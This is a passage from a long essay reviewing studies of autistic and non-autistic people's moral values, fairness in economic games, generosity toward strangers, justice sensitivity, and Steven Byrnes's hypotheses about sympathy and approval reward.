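A study this small would miss most differences of moderate size. The averages of two random samples differ somewhat even when the populations behind them do not. For groups of 25 and 23, the typical size of this chance variation, the standard error, is √(1/25 + 1/23), or 0.29 standard deviations. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect a real difference. For 80% power, the real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. It takes 1.96 standard errors to reach significance at the usual 5% level, and a further 0.84 for a typical sample to get that far four times out of five:

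smallest difference detectable with 80% power ≈ 2.8 × √(1/25 + 1/23) ≈ 0.8 standard deviations

If the true difference in the children's values were 0.5 standard deviations, the study would have about a 60% chance of failing to detect it. If the difference were a third of a standard deviation, roughly the average difference in social reward, that chance would be nearly 80%.

Autistic children averaged 13.2 on fairness and non-autistic children 10.4, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations (p = 0.07). The data are compatible with anything from almost no difference to a difference of more than a full standard deviation. The authority scores have a further problem because more than half of the answers were at the top of the scale, so a child who felt even more strongly could not show it.

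Researchers use equivalence testing to show that two groups are alike. They first decide how large a difference would matter, say 0.3 standard deviations. The data rule out a difference that large in either direction if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3. With groups of 25 and 23 children, the interval extends about 0.48 either side of the measured difference, so even identical averages would have failed the test. If the groups were truly identical, researchers would need about 190 people in each to have an 80% chance of passing.

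Values that shifted as much as social reward did, by about a third of a standard deviation, could hardly be called robust, so the margin should be well below that. A margin of 0.2 standard deviations would require about 430 people in each group, and no study of moral foundations in autism is that large.

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can also provide evidence that groups are similar, which a non-significant p-value alone does not. In *Psychological strengths and well-being*, autistic and non-autistic participants rated attention to detail as a personal strength about equally, with a difference of −0.09 and a Bayes factor of 0.17. That Bayes factor means the data were about six times more probable if the groups did not differ than under the alternative hypothesis.

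### Loyalty, authority and purity in adults

*Moral foundations in autistic people and people with systemizing minds* (2024), a larger study by Greenberg, Holt and colleagues, including Haidt, compared online questionnaire responses from 307 autistic and 415 non-autistic adult volunteers. Care scores did not differ significantly between the groups in either sex. Autistic women scored higher than non-autistic women on fairness and lower on loyalty and authority, while autistic and non-autistic men did not differ significantly on any foundation.

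According to the paper's abstract, autistic people scored lower on all three binding values, but the results do not fully support this claim. The results also do not show that autism affects only women's values. Greenberg and colleagues analysed the sexes separately and did not test whether the gap was larger in women. With 142 autistic and 116 non-autistic men, the study had 80% power only for differences of about 0.35 or more, so they could easily have missed a difference in men as large as the one they found in women.

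Autistic people of both sexes rated fairness above care. Non-autistic men did too, so this ranking is not unique to autism. Non-autistic women rated care above fairness.

Loustau, Dungan and Young (2024), in *Reduced Reporting of Social Comparison Emotions and Valuation of Group-Based Morals*, gave a similar questionnaire to two samples. The first, in Boston, had 18 autistic and 44 non-autistic adults. The second, recruited online after the researchers had registered their predictions, had 205 autistic and 238 non-autistic adults. In both samples, autistic participants endorsed binding values less than non-autistic participants, by 0.63 points on a six-point scale in person and 0.24 points online. The published effect sizes, −0.39 and −0.16, are smaller than the usual d values would be because they divide the gap by variation between questions as well as between people. The equivalent d values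 are about −0.7 and −0.27.

The table below puts the three studies on roughly the same scale, using the published averages and test statistics. Positive numbers mean that autistic participants scored higher, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Study | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempsey and colleagues, children | −0.06 | +0.58 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
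| Greenberg and colleagues, women | Not significant | +0.35* | −0.34* | −0.28* | Not significant |
| Greenberg and colleagues, men | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Loustau and colleagues, in person | +0.04 | +0.13 | −0.45 | −0.76* | −0.60* |
| Loustau and colleagues, online | +0.12 | +0.22* | −0.21* | −0.32* | −0.19* |

The care result from the online sample is the best evidence of similarity. Its 90% confidence interval runs from about −0.03 to 0.28, so it would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3 but not 0.2. Nobody chose a margin in advance.

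The online difference in binding values is small compared with ordinary political disagreement. Each step towards conservatism on a seven-step scale went with 0.31 points more endorsement of binding values, more than the gap between autistic and non-autistic participants. Loustau and colleagues had already adjusted this gap for politics, because their autistic participants were about half a step more liberal. Since people's politics partly express their values, the adjustment may have removed some of the real difference between the groups. Without it, the gap would have been about 0.4 points. Both groups rated binding values well below care and fairness, by about 1.4 points in the non-autistic group and 2.0 in the autistic group.

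Loustau and colleagues offer two explanations. Autistic people may pay less attention to who belongs to which group, or they may dislike ambiguity and so give less weight to offences that have no clear victim. The second explanation fits poorly with the children's severe judgements about using the wrong cutlery, which has no victim. The first fits better with *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* (Forbes, Hughes and colleagues, 2025), which found that autistic adults are more generous than non-autistic adults to people they do not feel close to.

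Exclusion might also explain the lower binding scores. Greenberg and colleagues had predicted these scores because autistic people are more often isolated, whether by choice or because others shut them out. People have less reason to be loyal to classmates and colleagues who have excluded them. If exclusion were the cause, autistic people might still be loyal to groups that accept them, and some autistic adults have told researchers that they feel more loyal to other autistic adults than to non-autistic people. Under this explanation, the lower scores would result from the environment (E in Pope's scheme) and would provide little evidence about innate reward.

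Anxiety is a less likely explanation. According to *Seasonal cycles in basic human values*, Americans endorse binding values most in spring and autumn, and their anxiety follows a similar cycle, while care and fairness show no consistent pattern. If anxious people endorse binding values more, anxiety should have raised autistic people's scores on those values. The seasonal cycle also suggests that, in people generally, binding values change more readily than care and fairness.

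### Envy and pleasure in other people's misfortune

Loustau and colleagues also measured envy, which is pain at another person's success, and schadenfreude, which is pleasure at another person's misfortune. Both involve an unfriendly kind of social reward. Participants imagined themselves as a person struggling to pursue certain goals. They then read about Sam, who shared those goals but was much more successful, and Don, who had different goals and ordinary success. They rated how they would feel if, for example, Sam had a high salary or received a disappointing bonus. The researchers subtracted the ratings for Don from those for Sam to isolate the effect of comparison with a rival.

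Autistic participants in Boston reported significantly less schadenfreude than non-autistic participants (an effect size of −0.74 on the scale that Loustau and colleagues used), but not significantly less envy (−0.32). Online, they reported significantly less envy (−0.29) but almost the same schadenfreude (−0.04). Autistic people may have a general tendency towards weaker social comparison, but it is not clear which emotion it affects.

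Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz (2023), in *Why Autistic Sociality is Different*, propose that autistic people are less interested in competing for social status, which would explain why they say a rival's salary bothers them less. Alexithymia could produce the same answers, because people who have trouble identifying envy will report less of it. Loustau and colleagues describe an earlier study in which autistic children expressed jealousy in words and actions about as much as other children, but found it harder to explain. Observing what people do when a rival succeeds would therefore be a better test than asking them to imagine it.

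### Values beyond the moral foundations

Much of what people care about has little to do with right and wrong, and learned values include such things as adventure and professional success. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's inventory covers ten broad values, which *Human values, civic participation, and wellbeing* lists as benevolence, universalism, self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity and tradition. No published study seems to have compared autistic and non-autistic people on this inventory, which is an important gap.

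Moral foundations scores cannot fill the gap. *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists* points out that Schwartz's questions address other people's welfare only indirectly. The benevolence questions, for instance, cover true friendship, loyalty, helpfulness, forgiveness and honesty. An autistic person who was content alone might rate friendship low and helpfulness high, and the average would hide the difference. Researchers would learn more by comparing answers to each question separately, since weak social reward should affect the friendship rating most directly.

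Inventories of character strengths come closer to covering the wider range of values. *Character Strengths in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder without Intellectual Impairment* used one to compare 32 autistic adults with 32 non-autistic adults. The non-autistic adults' top five strengths most often included humour, love, kindness and fairness. *Character Strengths Across Disabilities* reports that a sample of autistic adults most often named open-mindedness, creativity and love of learning. The method ranks each person's strengths against one another, so this apparent preference for ideas over people doesn't show that autistic adults are less kind. A woman who is very kind and even more curious will have kindness lower on her list than someone who is moderately kind and not curious at all. Strengths also describe what people think they are good at, which may differ from what they value.

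Beliefs can also affect the answers. *Less Illusion of a Just World in People with Formally Diagnosed Autism* (Bertrams, 2020) found that autistic people believe less strongly than others that people generally get what they deserve. Someone who sees more injustice may rate fairness as more relevant to moral decisions without caring about it more than other people do.

### Who the studies leave out

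Most of the people in these studies speak fluently and have no intellectual disability. In the official American count, 39.6% of autistic eight-year-olds with recorded cognitive ability had an intellectual disability. Loustau and colleagues' autistic participants in Boston had an average IQ of 117, and the online survey did not measure IQ. Greenberg and colleagues caution that their internet volunteers may not represent autistic people with intellectual disabilities, and Rajerison and colleagues studied only adults without intellectual disabilities. Dempsey and colleagues included children with a wider range of abilities than most studies do, but excluded one autistic child from the analysis because of low intellectual ability.

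The argument from autism would be considerably weaker if the people whose social reward is most altered were also the least tested. Nobody has established that they are, and how much a person speaks may not reflect how much they enjoy company. But Chevallier and colleagues found that adolescents with more marked autism expected the least pleasure from social situations, so the possibility is serious.

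Even among autistic people who can take part in studies, those with very low social reward may be too few to shift the average much. Suppose very low social reward shifts a person's values by one standard deviation, and a tenth of a study's autistic participants have it. If the rest do not differ from non-autistic people, the two groups' averages will differ by 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take nearly 1,600 people in each group. A study that selected people for low social reward would need far fewer.

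Some methods require little language. Dempsey and colleagues reduced the need for it by using pictures and red circles, and researchers have tested whether infants as young as 16 months expect someone to share things equally. Similar tasks might show whether a person who does not speak expects fair treatment or prefers a character who helps. They could not easily show how that person ranks loyalty against fairness, so the ranking of values may remain unknown for many autistic people.

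### Shared values and different weights

Care is the value that autistic and non-autistic people are most likely to share. No study found a significant difference between the groups, and the largest online comparison makes a large difference unlikely among autistic adults who can complete a questionnaire. Autistic people also seem to value fairness at least as much as others do, and perhaps slightly more, although the evidence that they value it more comes from one online sample and from the women in another.

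Autistic adults probably give loyalty, authority and purity somewhat less weight. The evidence is most consistent for authority and least consistent for purity, and none of these differences has appeared in children or in the one separate analysis of men. In the larger samples, the significant differences are between about 0.2 and 0.35 standard deviations, not far from the estimated difference in social reward. These studies therefore offer no evidence that binding values are robust to changes in social reward, though the similar sizes don't show that one difference causes the other. The case for robustness has to be based on care and fairness, but those values may depend on rewards that autism leaves intact.

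## Fairness, generosity and justice sensitivity

The evidence that autistic people value fairness at least as much as others do comes from questionnaires, where people can say that fairness matters without giving anything up. In economic games, players have to give up coins, points or stickers to share fairly or to punish someone who hasn't.

### Splitting ten coins

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) receives ten coins and offers some of them to another (the responder). If the responder accepts, the coins are split as proposed. If the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. The dictator game is the same, except that the responder can't refuse. Players who cared only about their own coins would offer one in the ultimatum game and none in the dictator game, and would accept any offer above zero. Adults seldom play like this. *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder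 Share Fairly and Reciprocally?* (Hartley and Fisher, 2018) reports that adults consistently offer 40–45% of the coins in the ultimatum game and 20–25% in the dictator game, and usually refuse offers that seem unfair.

Comparing the two games helps to separate generosity from strategy. An offer of four coins is a gift in the dictator game, but in the ultimatum game it may also be meant to avoid a refusal. A proposer who struggles to predict what others will accept might offer too little in the ultimatum game and still be as generous as anyone else in the dictator game.

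*The development of interpersonal strategy* (Sally and Hill, 2006) compared 18 autistic children aged 6 to 15 with 51 non-autistic children aged six, eight or ten. The children played on a laptop for points that they later exchanged for stickers. In the dictator game, the autistic children offered about as much as the others. In the ultimatum game, most non-autistic children offered an equal split of the ten points, but many autistic children offered one point or none, particularly those who had failed a false-belief task. When responding to offers of three points or fewer, autistic children refused about 70% and non-autistic children refused 89%. The autistic children were also more likely to refuse fair offers.

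Greed could explain why a child accepts two points out of ten, but not why the same child refuses five, since refusing forfeits the points. A strong dislike of unfairness explains neither choice. It seems more likely that some of the autistic children were unsure what refusing was meant to achieve, or what offers other people expect. Sally and Hill thought the differences between the groups were less dramatic than they had expected.

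Hartley and Fisher suspected that points on a screen meant little to some children, so they used real stickers and a hand puppet called Jack or Jill as the other player. They matched 15 autistic children, with an average age of nine, to 18 non-autistic children, with an average age of four, who understood about the same number of words. In each round, the child or the puppet had eight stickers to divide. In the ultimatum game, the autistic children offered 3.2 stickers on average and the non-autistic children 3.4, not a significant difference. Both groups offered more when the puppet could refuse than when it couldn't, so the autistic children apparently understood that a low offer was risky. The two groups also mentioned fairness about equally often when they explained their choices.

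The difference was in how the children responded to the puppet's previous offer. The puppet offered four stickers in one round and one in another, and the table shows what the children offered next in the ultimatum game.

| Puppet's offer | Child's next offer | Autistic | Non-autistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four stickers | Fair | 56% | 93% |
| Four stickers | Favoured the child | 44% | 7% |
| One sticker | Fair | 25% | 36% |
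| One sticker | Favoured the child | 42% | 64% |
| One sticker | Favoured the puppet | 33% | 0% |

After a fair offer, the autistic children shared less than the others. Hartley and Fisher point out that children who don't return fair treatment may find it harder to make friends. After an unfair offer, a third of the autistic children's offers gave the puppet more than half, and no non-autistic child offered that much. Responding generously to an unfair offer is a failing only if reciprocity is the right standard. The autistic children's offers seem to have depended less on whether the puppet had treated them fairly. Each child had only one or two chances to answer an earlier offer, so these figures could easily change in a larger study.

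Autistic children were also significantly more likely to accept the single sticker. Simply Psychology's *Justice Sensitivity in Autism* describes a 2020 study of 31 autistic children and teenagers, in which the autistic children again refused fewer unfair shares than non-autistic children did. Among the teenagers, the difference was too small to be sure of. But a child who accepts one sticker out of eight may still resent the split. Refusing would punish the proposer and lose the child the sticker, which the child may still want.

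Two experiments described by Hartley and Fisher avoid this problem because nobody could refuse. In one, by Schmitz and colleagues, children aged 9 to 14 chose between giving each player one coin and giving one player two coins and the other one. Both groups usually chose equality, but autistic children were more willing to accept inequality, whether it favoured them or the other player. In the other, by Paulus and Rosal-Grifoll, autistic children aged three to six gave most of what they had to the other recipients, while non-autistic children split it equally. On this evidence, autistic children insist less on equal shares than other children do, but are not more selfish.

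### Giving to people who are not friends

Most people will give up more for a friend than for someone they have met once. Psychologists call this decline social discounting. They ask participants to place other people on a scale of emotional distance, from 1 for the person closest to them to 100 for a complete stranger. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* gives the usual formula:

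v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here N is the recipient's distance, v is how much the participant will give up for that recipient, and V₀ is how much they would give up if distance made no difference. The rate k is how quickly generosity falls with distance. If V₀ is six coins, a participant with a k of 0.02 would give up three coins for someone at distance 50, and one with a k of 0.05 would give up only 1.7. For the closest person, they would give up almost the same amount, 5.9 and 5.7 coins.

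Studies in Japan and Germany found that autistic adults were about as generous as non-autistic adults to people close to them, and more generous to people they barely knew. But in both studies the generous option was the same equal split every time, so anyone who liked to keep choosing the same option would have seemed generous toward people they barely knew.

To rule this out, Forbes and colleagues gave 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults in London a different task. For each of six recipients, participants divided money six times using a slider with nine positions, and each slider offered a different set of splits. A computer would pick 12 of the choices at random and pay them out, so participants had a reason to answer honestly. The researchers turned each person's choices into an angle:

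angle = arctan[(average given to the other − 50) / (average kept − 50)]

An angle of 45° means the participant gave as much as they kept, on average, and smaller angles mean they kept more. In the table, a positive d means the autistic group was more generous.

| Distance of the recipient | Autistic | Non-autistic | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (closest person) | 39.6° | 40.5° | −0.06 |
| 5 | 35.7° | 30.6° | +0.36 |
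| 10 | 31.9° | 26.7° | +0.32 |
| 20 | 28.2° | 21.3° | +0.46 |
| 50 (someone whose name they had forgotten) | 20.4° | 7.8° | +0.78 |
| 100 (complete stranger) | 15.3° | 6.0° | +0.52 |

Generosity fell significantly less steeply with distance in the autistic group. Among the individual distances, only the difference at 50 was significant after correction for multiple tests. With groups of this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.25. Repetitive answering doesn't explain the result, because autistic participants varied their choices between recipients as much as non-autistic participants did. The two groups also had similar attitudes to money.

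A fourth study, from 2019, used a different task, however, and found that autistic adolescents and young adults were less generous to people close to them than their non-autistic peers were. All participants in these studies could speak and lived in high-income countries.

### A difference in values, and perhaps a more impartial one

Forbes and colleagues' result is better evidence of a difference in values than the ultimatum results are. A forgotten acquaintance can't refuse the money and will never repay it, so the participant doesn't need to guess what that person thinks. The choice depends mainly on how much the participant cares about someone else's gain compared with their own. Autistic and non-autistic participants considered the same things but on average weighted them differently, which is a difference in how people rank their values.

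Some people would call the autistic participants' choices more impartial. Many moral philosophers hold that a stranger's welfare matters as much as a friend's, and that caring less about it is a bias, however natural. The Autism Research Institute's *autistic adults show enhanced generosity toward strangers* quotes the German researchers, who wrote of "enhanced rationality" in autism because closeness and the wording of the choices had less influence on autistic participants. Findings from other groups help to interpret the direction of the difference. *Unselfish traits* found that people with a record of extraordinary altruism also placed more value on the welfare of distant others. *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite in 288 people with very high scores for psychopathy, a personality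 type that includes indifference to other people's suffering.

However, the evidence shows only that the autistic participants were more impartial, not that they were completely impartial. Their average angle still fell by 24° between the closest person and the stranger, compared with 34° for non-autistic participants. Someone who thinks friends have a special claim on us needn't regard the steeper decline as a bias. But that person would have little reason to object to the autistic participants' choices, because they were no less generous to the people closest to them and the extra money for strangers came out of their own share.

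It isn't clear why they gave it. Forbes and colleagues suggest that autistic people apply norms of fairness more consistently, whoever the recipient is, but they have not tested this. The results contradict the simplest prediction from weak social reward. If people share because another person's pleasure is rewarding, autistic adults should have given less, with the widest gap for the people whose pleasure matters most to them. Either generosity doesn't depend much on the part of social reward that autism tends to weaken, or these adults had ordinary social reward. The study didn't measure social reward, so it can't distinguish the two.

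One experiment did find the lower generosity that weak social reward would predict. Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012), in *Reduced social preferences in autism*, had participants make real donations to 50 charities concerned with people, mental health, animals or the environment. The 16 autistic adults gave less overall than the non-autistic adults, and their donations to charities for people were disproportionately low. These charities help strangers, so the result is hard to reconcile with greater generosity to strangers. However, donations also depend on whether people trust a charity to use the money well, and some autistic participants may have cared more about particular causes. Three studies that measured generosity more directly probably outweigh one with 16 autistic participants, but this result is a reason not to describe autistic people as simply more generous.

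### Lying for a friend and lying for a group

Choosing whether to tell the truth can also set fairness against loyalty. In *Exploring Lie Frequency and Emotional Experiences of Deceptive Decision Making*, Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues tested the common stereotype that autistic people can't or don't lie. They asked 56 autistic and 58 non-autistic students at Lancaster University how often they lied in general and how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The groups did not differ significantly on either measure. Autistic students reported an average of 1.8 lies in the past day, and non-autistic students reported 2.2.

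The students also said whether they would lie in 12 imagined situations to help or protect themselves, another person or a group they belonged to. Autistic and non-autistic students did not differ significantly in their willingness to lie for themselves or for another person. In a situation about a new hat, 62% of each would have lied. But autistic students were significantly less willing to lie for a group. On average, they would have lied in about 25% of the group situations, compared with 40% for non-autistic students. In a group situation about a sports game, 29% of autistic students and 47% of non-autistic students would have lied.

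This fits the slightly lower scores for loyalty that autistic adults give on moral foundations questionnaires. A stricter rule against lying would not by itself explain the result, because it should also have made autistic students less willing to lie about the hat. Blackhurst and colleagues suggest two other explanations. Autistic students may have had less experience of groups that expect members to cover for one another, or they may have imagined a group of non-autistic people they felt little attachment to. They might have been more willing to lie for autistic friends.

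Autistic students also expected to feel more guilt when lying, to find it harder and to be less convincing. A student who expects other people to see through a lie has a practical reason to tell the truth, and both groups of students thought they would be least convincing when lying for a group. Imagined choices may not match real ones, since the number of situations in which students said they would lie was not significantly related to how often they reported lying in daily life.

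Evidence about speaking up for other people is thinner. Simply Psychology describes a Dutch study of bullying with 260 autistic and 743 non-autistic adolescents. Autistic boys were more likely than non-autistic boys to defend the victim, but also more likely to stay out of it. The two groups attended different kinds of school, where bullying and the expected response to it may differ. In a smaller experiment, autistic adolescents and young adults were far more likely than non-autistic ones to refuse money for themselves that would also have benefited a morally bad cause.

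### What justice sensitivity is

Many autistic people say they have an unusually strong sense of justice. The closest trait that psychologists measure is justice sensitivity. *An English-Language adaptation and validation of the Justice Sensitivity Short Scales–8 (JSS-8)* lists four signs of high justice sensitivity: seeing injustice more often, feeling stronger emotions about it, finding it harder to stop thinking about it and being more motivated to put it right.

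The standard measure of justice sensitivity is the Justice Sensitivity Inventory. As *Acute lorazepam administration does not significantly affect moral attitudes or judgments* explains, the inventory has ten statements for each of four perspectives, and people rate how well each statement describes them from 0 to 5. Suppose a manager gives most of the team's bonus to a friend who did little of the work. The manager is the perpetrator, the friend is the beneficiary, a colleague who did more and got less is the victim, and someone in another department who hears about it is an observer.

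According to *Responses Toward Injustice Shaped by Justice Sensitivity*, people with high victim sensitivity tend to respond to injustice with anger, those with high observer sensitivity with indignation, and those with high beneficiary or perpetrator sensitivity with guilt. People who score high on one of these four sensitivities tend to score high on the others, presumably because all four involve some concern for justice. But victim sensitivity also involves self-interest. *Interrelations of Justice, Rejection, Provocation, and Moral Disgust Sensitivity* reports that it correlates with jealousy, hostility and antisocial behaviour, and that victim-sensitive people readily suspect others of bad intentions. They may stop cooperating early so that nobody can take advantage of them.

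Researchers therefore often combine the observer, beneficiary and perpetrator scores into a measure of concern for others and keep the victim score separate. A claim that autistic people have higher justice sensitivity could mean that they feel worse when other people suffer injustice, or that they more readily feel wronged themselves. The first would be evidence of a strong moral value, but the second might not be.

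### Where the claim about autism comes from

Websites about neurodiversity often present justice sensitivity as a feature of autism. Neurodivergent Insights' *Justice Sensitivity* says it often comes up in discussions of autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), though not every neurodivergent person has it. Stimpunks' *Justice Sensitivity* cites a 2015 finding that participants with ADHD reported higher justice sensitivity, then asks why neurodivergent people in general are prone to it. This extends the finding to autistic people, whom the research did not test.

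The evidence linking ADHD to justice sensitivity is reasonably good. Simply Psychology describes a survey of 1,235 young people in which those with more ADHD traits scored higher on justice sensitivity questionnaires. As of late 2026, however, no published study appears to have given a validated justice sensitivity questionnaire to people diagnosed with autism. Many autistic people also have ADHD, so a future study would need to measure both. Otherwise, participants with both conditions might account for a high average in the autistic group.

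The evidence from autism is mainly testimony and clinical impressions. In *I fit the category of the box*, researchers asked autistic women and gender-diverse people what they thought of the questionnaires used to assess autism. Some were surprised to find no questions about justice, and one called it "such a fundamental part of being autistic". Participants often linked a strong sense of justice to strong empathy. In *Moral distress and moral injury in the context of autism*, Al-Attar and Worthington (2024) draw on clinical experience to propose, as a hypothesis for research, that some autistic people are more easily distressed by moral wrongs, react more intensely and take longer to recover.

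Testimony of this kind is good evidence that many autistic people react strongly to injustice. It is much weaker evidence that they react more strongly than non-autistic people, because nobody can feel how much injustice bothers somebody else, and people may not show how they feel. If an autistic employee's colleagues say nothing when the manager gives his friend the bonus, she may conclude that they don't mind, when they are furious but afraid for their jobs. Asking both groups the same questions would allow a better comparison, though it would still rely on people to rate their own feelings.

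### Believing that the world is unjust

Bertrams's study, which people sometimes cite on this subject, measured something different, belief in a just world. He asked 588 Americans, 60 of them with a formal autism diagnosis, how far they agreed with seven statements such as "I feel that most people get what they are entitled to have". Total scores could run from 7 to 49, with 28 as the neutral midpoint. The non-autistic average was 27.4, almost exactly neutral, and the autistic average was 20.4, which amounts to mild disagreement. The gap of 0.73 standard deviations remained about as large after Bertrams allowed for age, gender and reasoning ability.

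Belief in a just world is about how the world works, whereas justice sensitivity is about how a person responds to injustice. A cynic may think that life is unfair and not be troubled by it, while someone who believes that people usually get what they deserve may be horrified by the exceptions. The belief can even work against justice sensitivity, because people sometimes protect it by blaming victims for what happened to them, which someone without the belief has less reason to do.

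A weak belief in a just world might still contribute to justice sensitivity. A person who doesn't assume that victims earned their misfortune will see more events as injustices. Al-Attar and Worthington also cite research suggesting that belief in a fair world protects people against lasting harm from moral wrongs, so those without it may find injustice more painful.

Bertrams favours the explanation that autistic people see the world more realistically. His autistic participants scored lower on a measure of self-deception, based on how far people agree with flattering claims about their own judgment. But they were also less likely to believe that life had treated them fairly, and more likely to think that what happened to them was outside their control. They may have had good reason, since 37% of them were unemployed, compared with 12% of the non-autistic participants. Bertrams measured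 everything only once, so the study can't show whether unfair treatment weakened their belief in a just world.

### Concern for fairness, attachment to rules or experience of mistreatment

If autistic people do react more strongly to unfairness, there are at least three possible explanations. They might care more about fairness itself. They might dislike broken rules. Al-Attar and Worthington emphasise this second explanation, suggesting that some autistic people need others to be predictable, so that even a minor breach feels like a loss of order. Or autistic people might have learned to watch for injustice because they have suffered so much of it. Simply Psychology cites a review of 34 studies in which 44% of autistic people had been victims of bullying or other mistreatment. In interviews with 20 autistic adults in Australia, participants often traced their passion for social justice to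 their own experience of injustice or bullying.

Everyday examples rarely distinguish between these explanations. In one study during the COVID-19 pandemic, a main source of stress for autistic people was worry that others would ignore social distancing rules. Someone might worry about this because it is unfair to vulnerable people, because they think rules should be followed, or because they are afraid of becoming ill. Similarly, someone who jumps a queue breaks a rule, treats others unfairly and may remind an autistic man of the boys who pushed past him at school.

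Researchers could separate the explanations with situations in which they predict different reactions.

| Situation | Concern for fairness | Attachment to rules | Experience of mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows a rule that treats someone unfairly | Strong | Weak | Strong if it resembles the person's own experience |
| Someone breaks a harmless rule | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| A stranger suffers a wrong unlike any the person has known | Strong | Strong only if it breaks a rule | Weak |
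| The person gains from an unfair decision | Strong | Strong only if it breaks a rule | Weak |

The evidence is mixed. Autistic children judged harmless breaches of convention, such as eating soup with a fork, more severely than other children did, which suggests some attachment to rules. But they were also more willing to accept an unequal split of coins, even one in their own favour, whereas a strong concern for fairness would make them less willing. Autistic adults gave up money for people they barely knew. Mistreatment probably doesn't explain this, since there is no obvious reason it would make someone more generous to strangers. A rule of sharing equally would explain it about as well as a concern for fairness would. Children and adults may differ, or the adults who volunteer for such studies may be unusual.

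The distinction between fairness and rules is also less sharp than the table implies, because applying the same rule to everyone is one of the oldest ideas of fairness. A student who is furious that the teacher let a favourite hand in homework late may care about the deadline itself, or about the teacher enforcing it for some people and not others. If she would still be angry if the teacher dropped the deadline for the whole class, she is attached to the rule, but if that would satisfy her, she probably wanted equal treatment.

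Justice sensitivity in autistic people would support the argument for value robustness only if it came from concern for fairness. That concern would be a learned value that has survived, or even grown stronger, alongside whatever autism changes in social reward. Attachment to rules would be a different motive, and mistreatment is part of a person's environment.

Imagined situations would not be enough to test whether mistreatment explains the difference in scores. Researchers could give the inventory to autistic and non-autistic people who have suffered similar amounts of bullying. If the two groups scored alike, mistreatment would probably account for the difference. Comparing scores across the perspectives would also help, since years of bullying should raise the victim score most, while concern for fairness should also raise the beneficiary and perpetrator scores. An even better study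 would start with young children, before most of the bullying happens, and follow them as they grow up. The inventory's 40 written statements would be too difficult for young children, but they might manage a task with stickers and a puppet.

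## Wanting company, wanting approval and caring about others

Care and fairness are the values that autistic and non-autistic people most clearly share. Premise 4 requires that this is not explained by something that autism leaves intact. One possible explanation is a kind of social reward that autism does not alter. Chevallier and colleagues divided social motivation by what people do (orienting, seeking and maintaining), but social reward can also be divided by what about other people pleases or pains us.

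Suppose three people visit the same neighbour in hospital. Ruth takes pleasure in company and enjoys the neighbour's stories. Owen takes pleasure in approval and likes to be thought of as a good friend. Dana feels pleasure or pain at how someone else fares, and is relieved to see the neighbour in less pain. If the neighbour is asleep, Ruth misses the stories, but Owen can still leave a signed card and Dana can still ask the nurse how the neighbour slept. Most people probably have all three kinds of social reward, in different proportions.

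Infants seem to take pleasure in others doing well, even when they get no credit for it. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which infants' pupils, which widen with attention, narrowed after someone in need got help, whether the infant or another person had provided it. If infants wanted only the credit, their pupils should have narrowed only when they were the ones who helped.

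Social reward is estimated to be about a third of a standard deviation weaker in autism, but most of the experiments behind that estimate do not separate wanting company, wanting approval and caring about others. A photograph of a smiling woman, shown after a fast button press, is perhaps closest to approval, though the woman does not know the participant exists. Brain activity does not show which kind a task measures either. According to *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, activity in the striatum rises when people gain a good reputation, give to charity or watch someone else succeed. None of the scanner tasks with smiling strangers tested whether autistic people get less pleasure from a friend's recovery.

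### Byrnes's hypothesis about sympathy and approval

Genes can make sugar rewarding because the tongue has receptors for it, but there is no receptor for a friend's happiness. A child learns the concepts of a friend and of happiness from experience, and the brain stores them in a form that the genes could not have anticipated. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Steven Byrnes proposes a way round this problem:

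1. Innate detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus respond to faces, voices and other signs of a person. They switch on a signal that means, roughly, "I am thinking of a person".
2. Learning circuits come to predict this signal, so that the thought of an absent friend can also switch it on.
3. While the signal is on, attention turns away from one's own bodily feelings for a fraction of a second. Any feeling that comes to mind in that moment is therefore one that the brain associates with the other person.
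4. Other circuits have already learned which thoughts accompany one's own pleasure and displeasure. They now respond to how the other person seems to feel.
5. The brain converts this response into reward or punishment.

Byrnes describes the last step in words, but a simple formula captures most of it:

r = f × a × p

Here p is how much pleasure the other person seems to feel, and it is negative if they seem to be suffering. The term f is positive for someone who feels like a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the jolt of arousal that marks an encounter as important. A friend's pain makes r negative, so easing that pain is a relief to the helper too. An enemy's pain makes r positive, which would explain schadenfreude.

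In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes calls what this circuit produces Sympathy Reward when we respond to a friend's feelings in general, and Approval Reward when the friend is thinking about us. When someone catches our eye, for example, the circuit responds to their feelings, which are probably about us at that moment. Over many such moments, we learn to want that person to feel good about us, not merely to feel good. Byrnes thinks much of people's wish for credit, fear of blame and pride in following social norms comes from this.

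These are hypotheses about brain circuits, and nobody has identified the cells that would make up this circuit. Byrnes is confident about the innate detectors but calls his accounts of particular social instincts speculative and "oversimplified at best".

He attributes loneliness and the general urge to think about and be with other people to separate circuits. If he is right, a person could be born with little pleasure in company and still have Sympathy Reward at full strength, which is why the distinction matters for premise 4.

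Byrnes also guesses that many autistic people's arousal is easily triggered, so they react strongly even to a voice across the room, when the speaker isn't thinking about them. He supposes that they find eye contact and direct approaches so overwhelming that they avoid them, so their circuit fires mostly when the other person's attention is elsewhere. This would leave them with fairly typical compassion but a weak wish to be admired. He gives no measurements to support this, and many autistic people camouflage despite the great strain, which is evidence against his guess if they do it to be liked.

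If the guess is right, autism is also a different natural experiment from the one the argument describes. In Byrnes's account, the circuit that produces Approval Reward is the same in autistic people and everyone else. Autistic people differ from birth in arousal, and they develop a weaker wish for approval because they avoid the encounters that would have strengthened it. Finding that they have ordinary values would therefore not show what happens to a mind built without Approval Reward.

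### Giving to charity with someone watching

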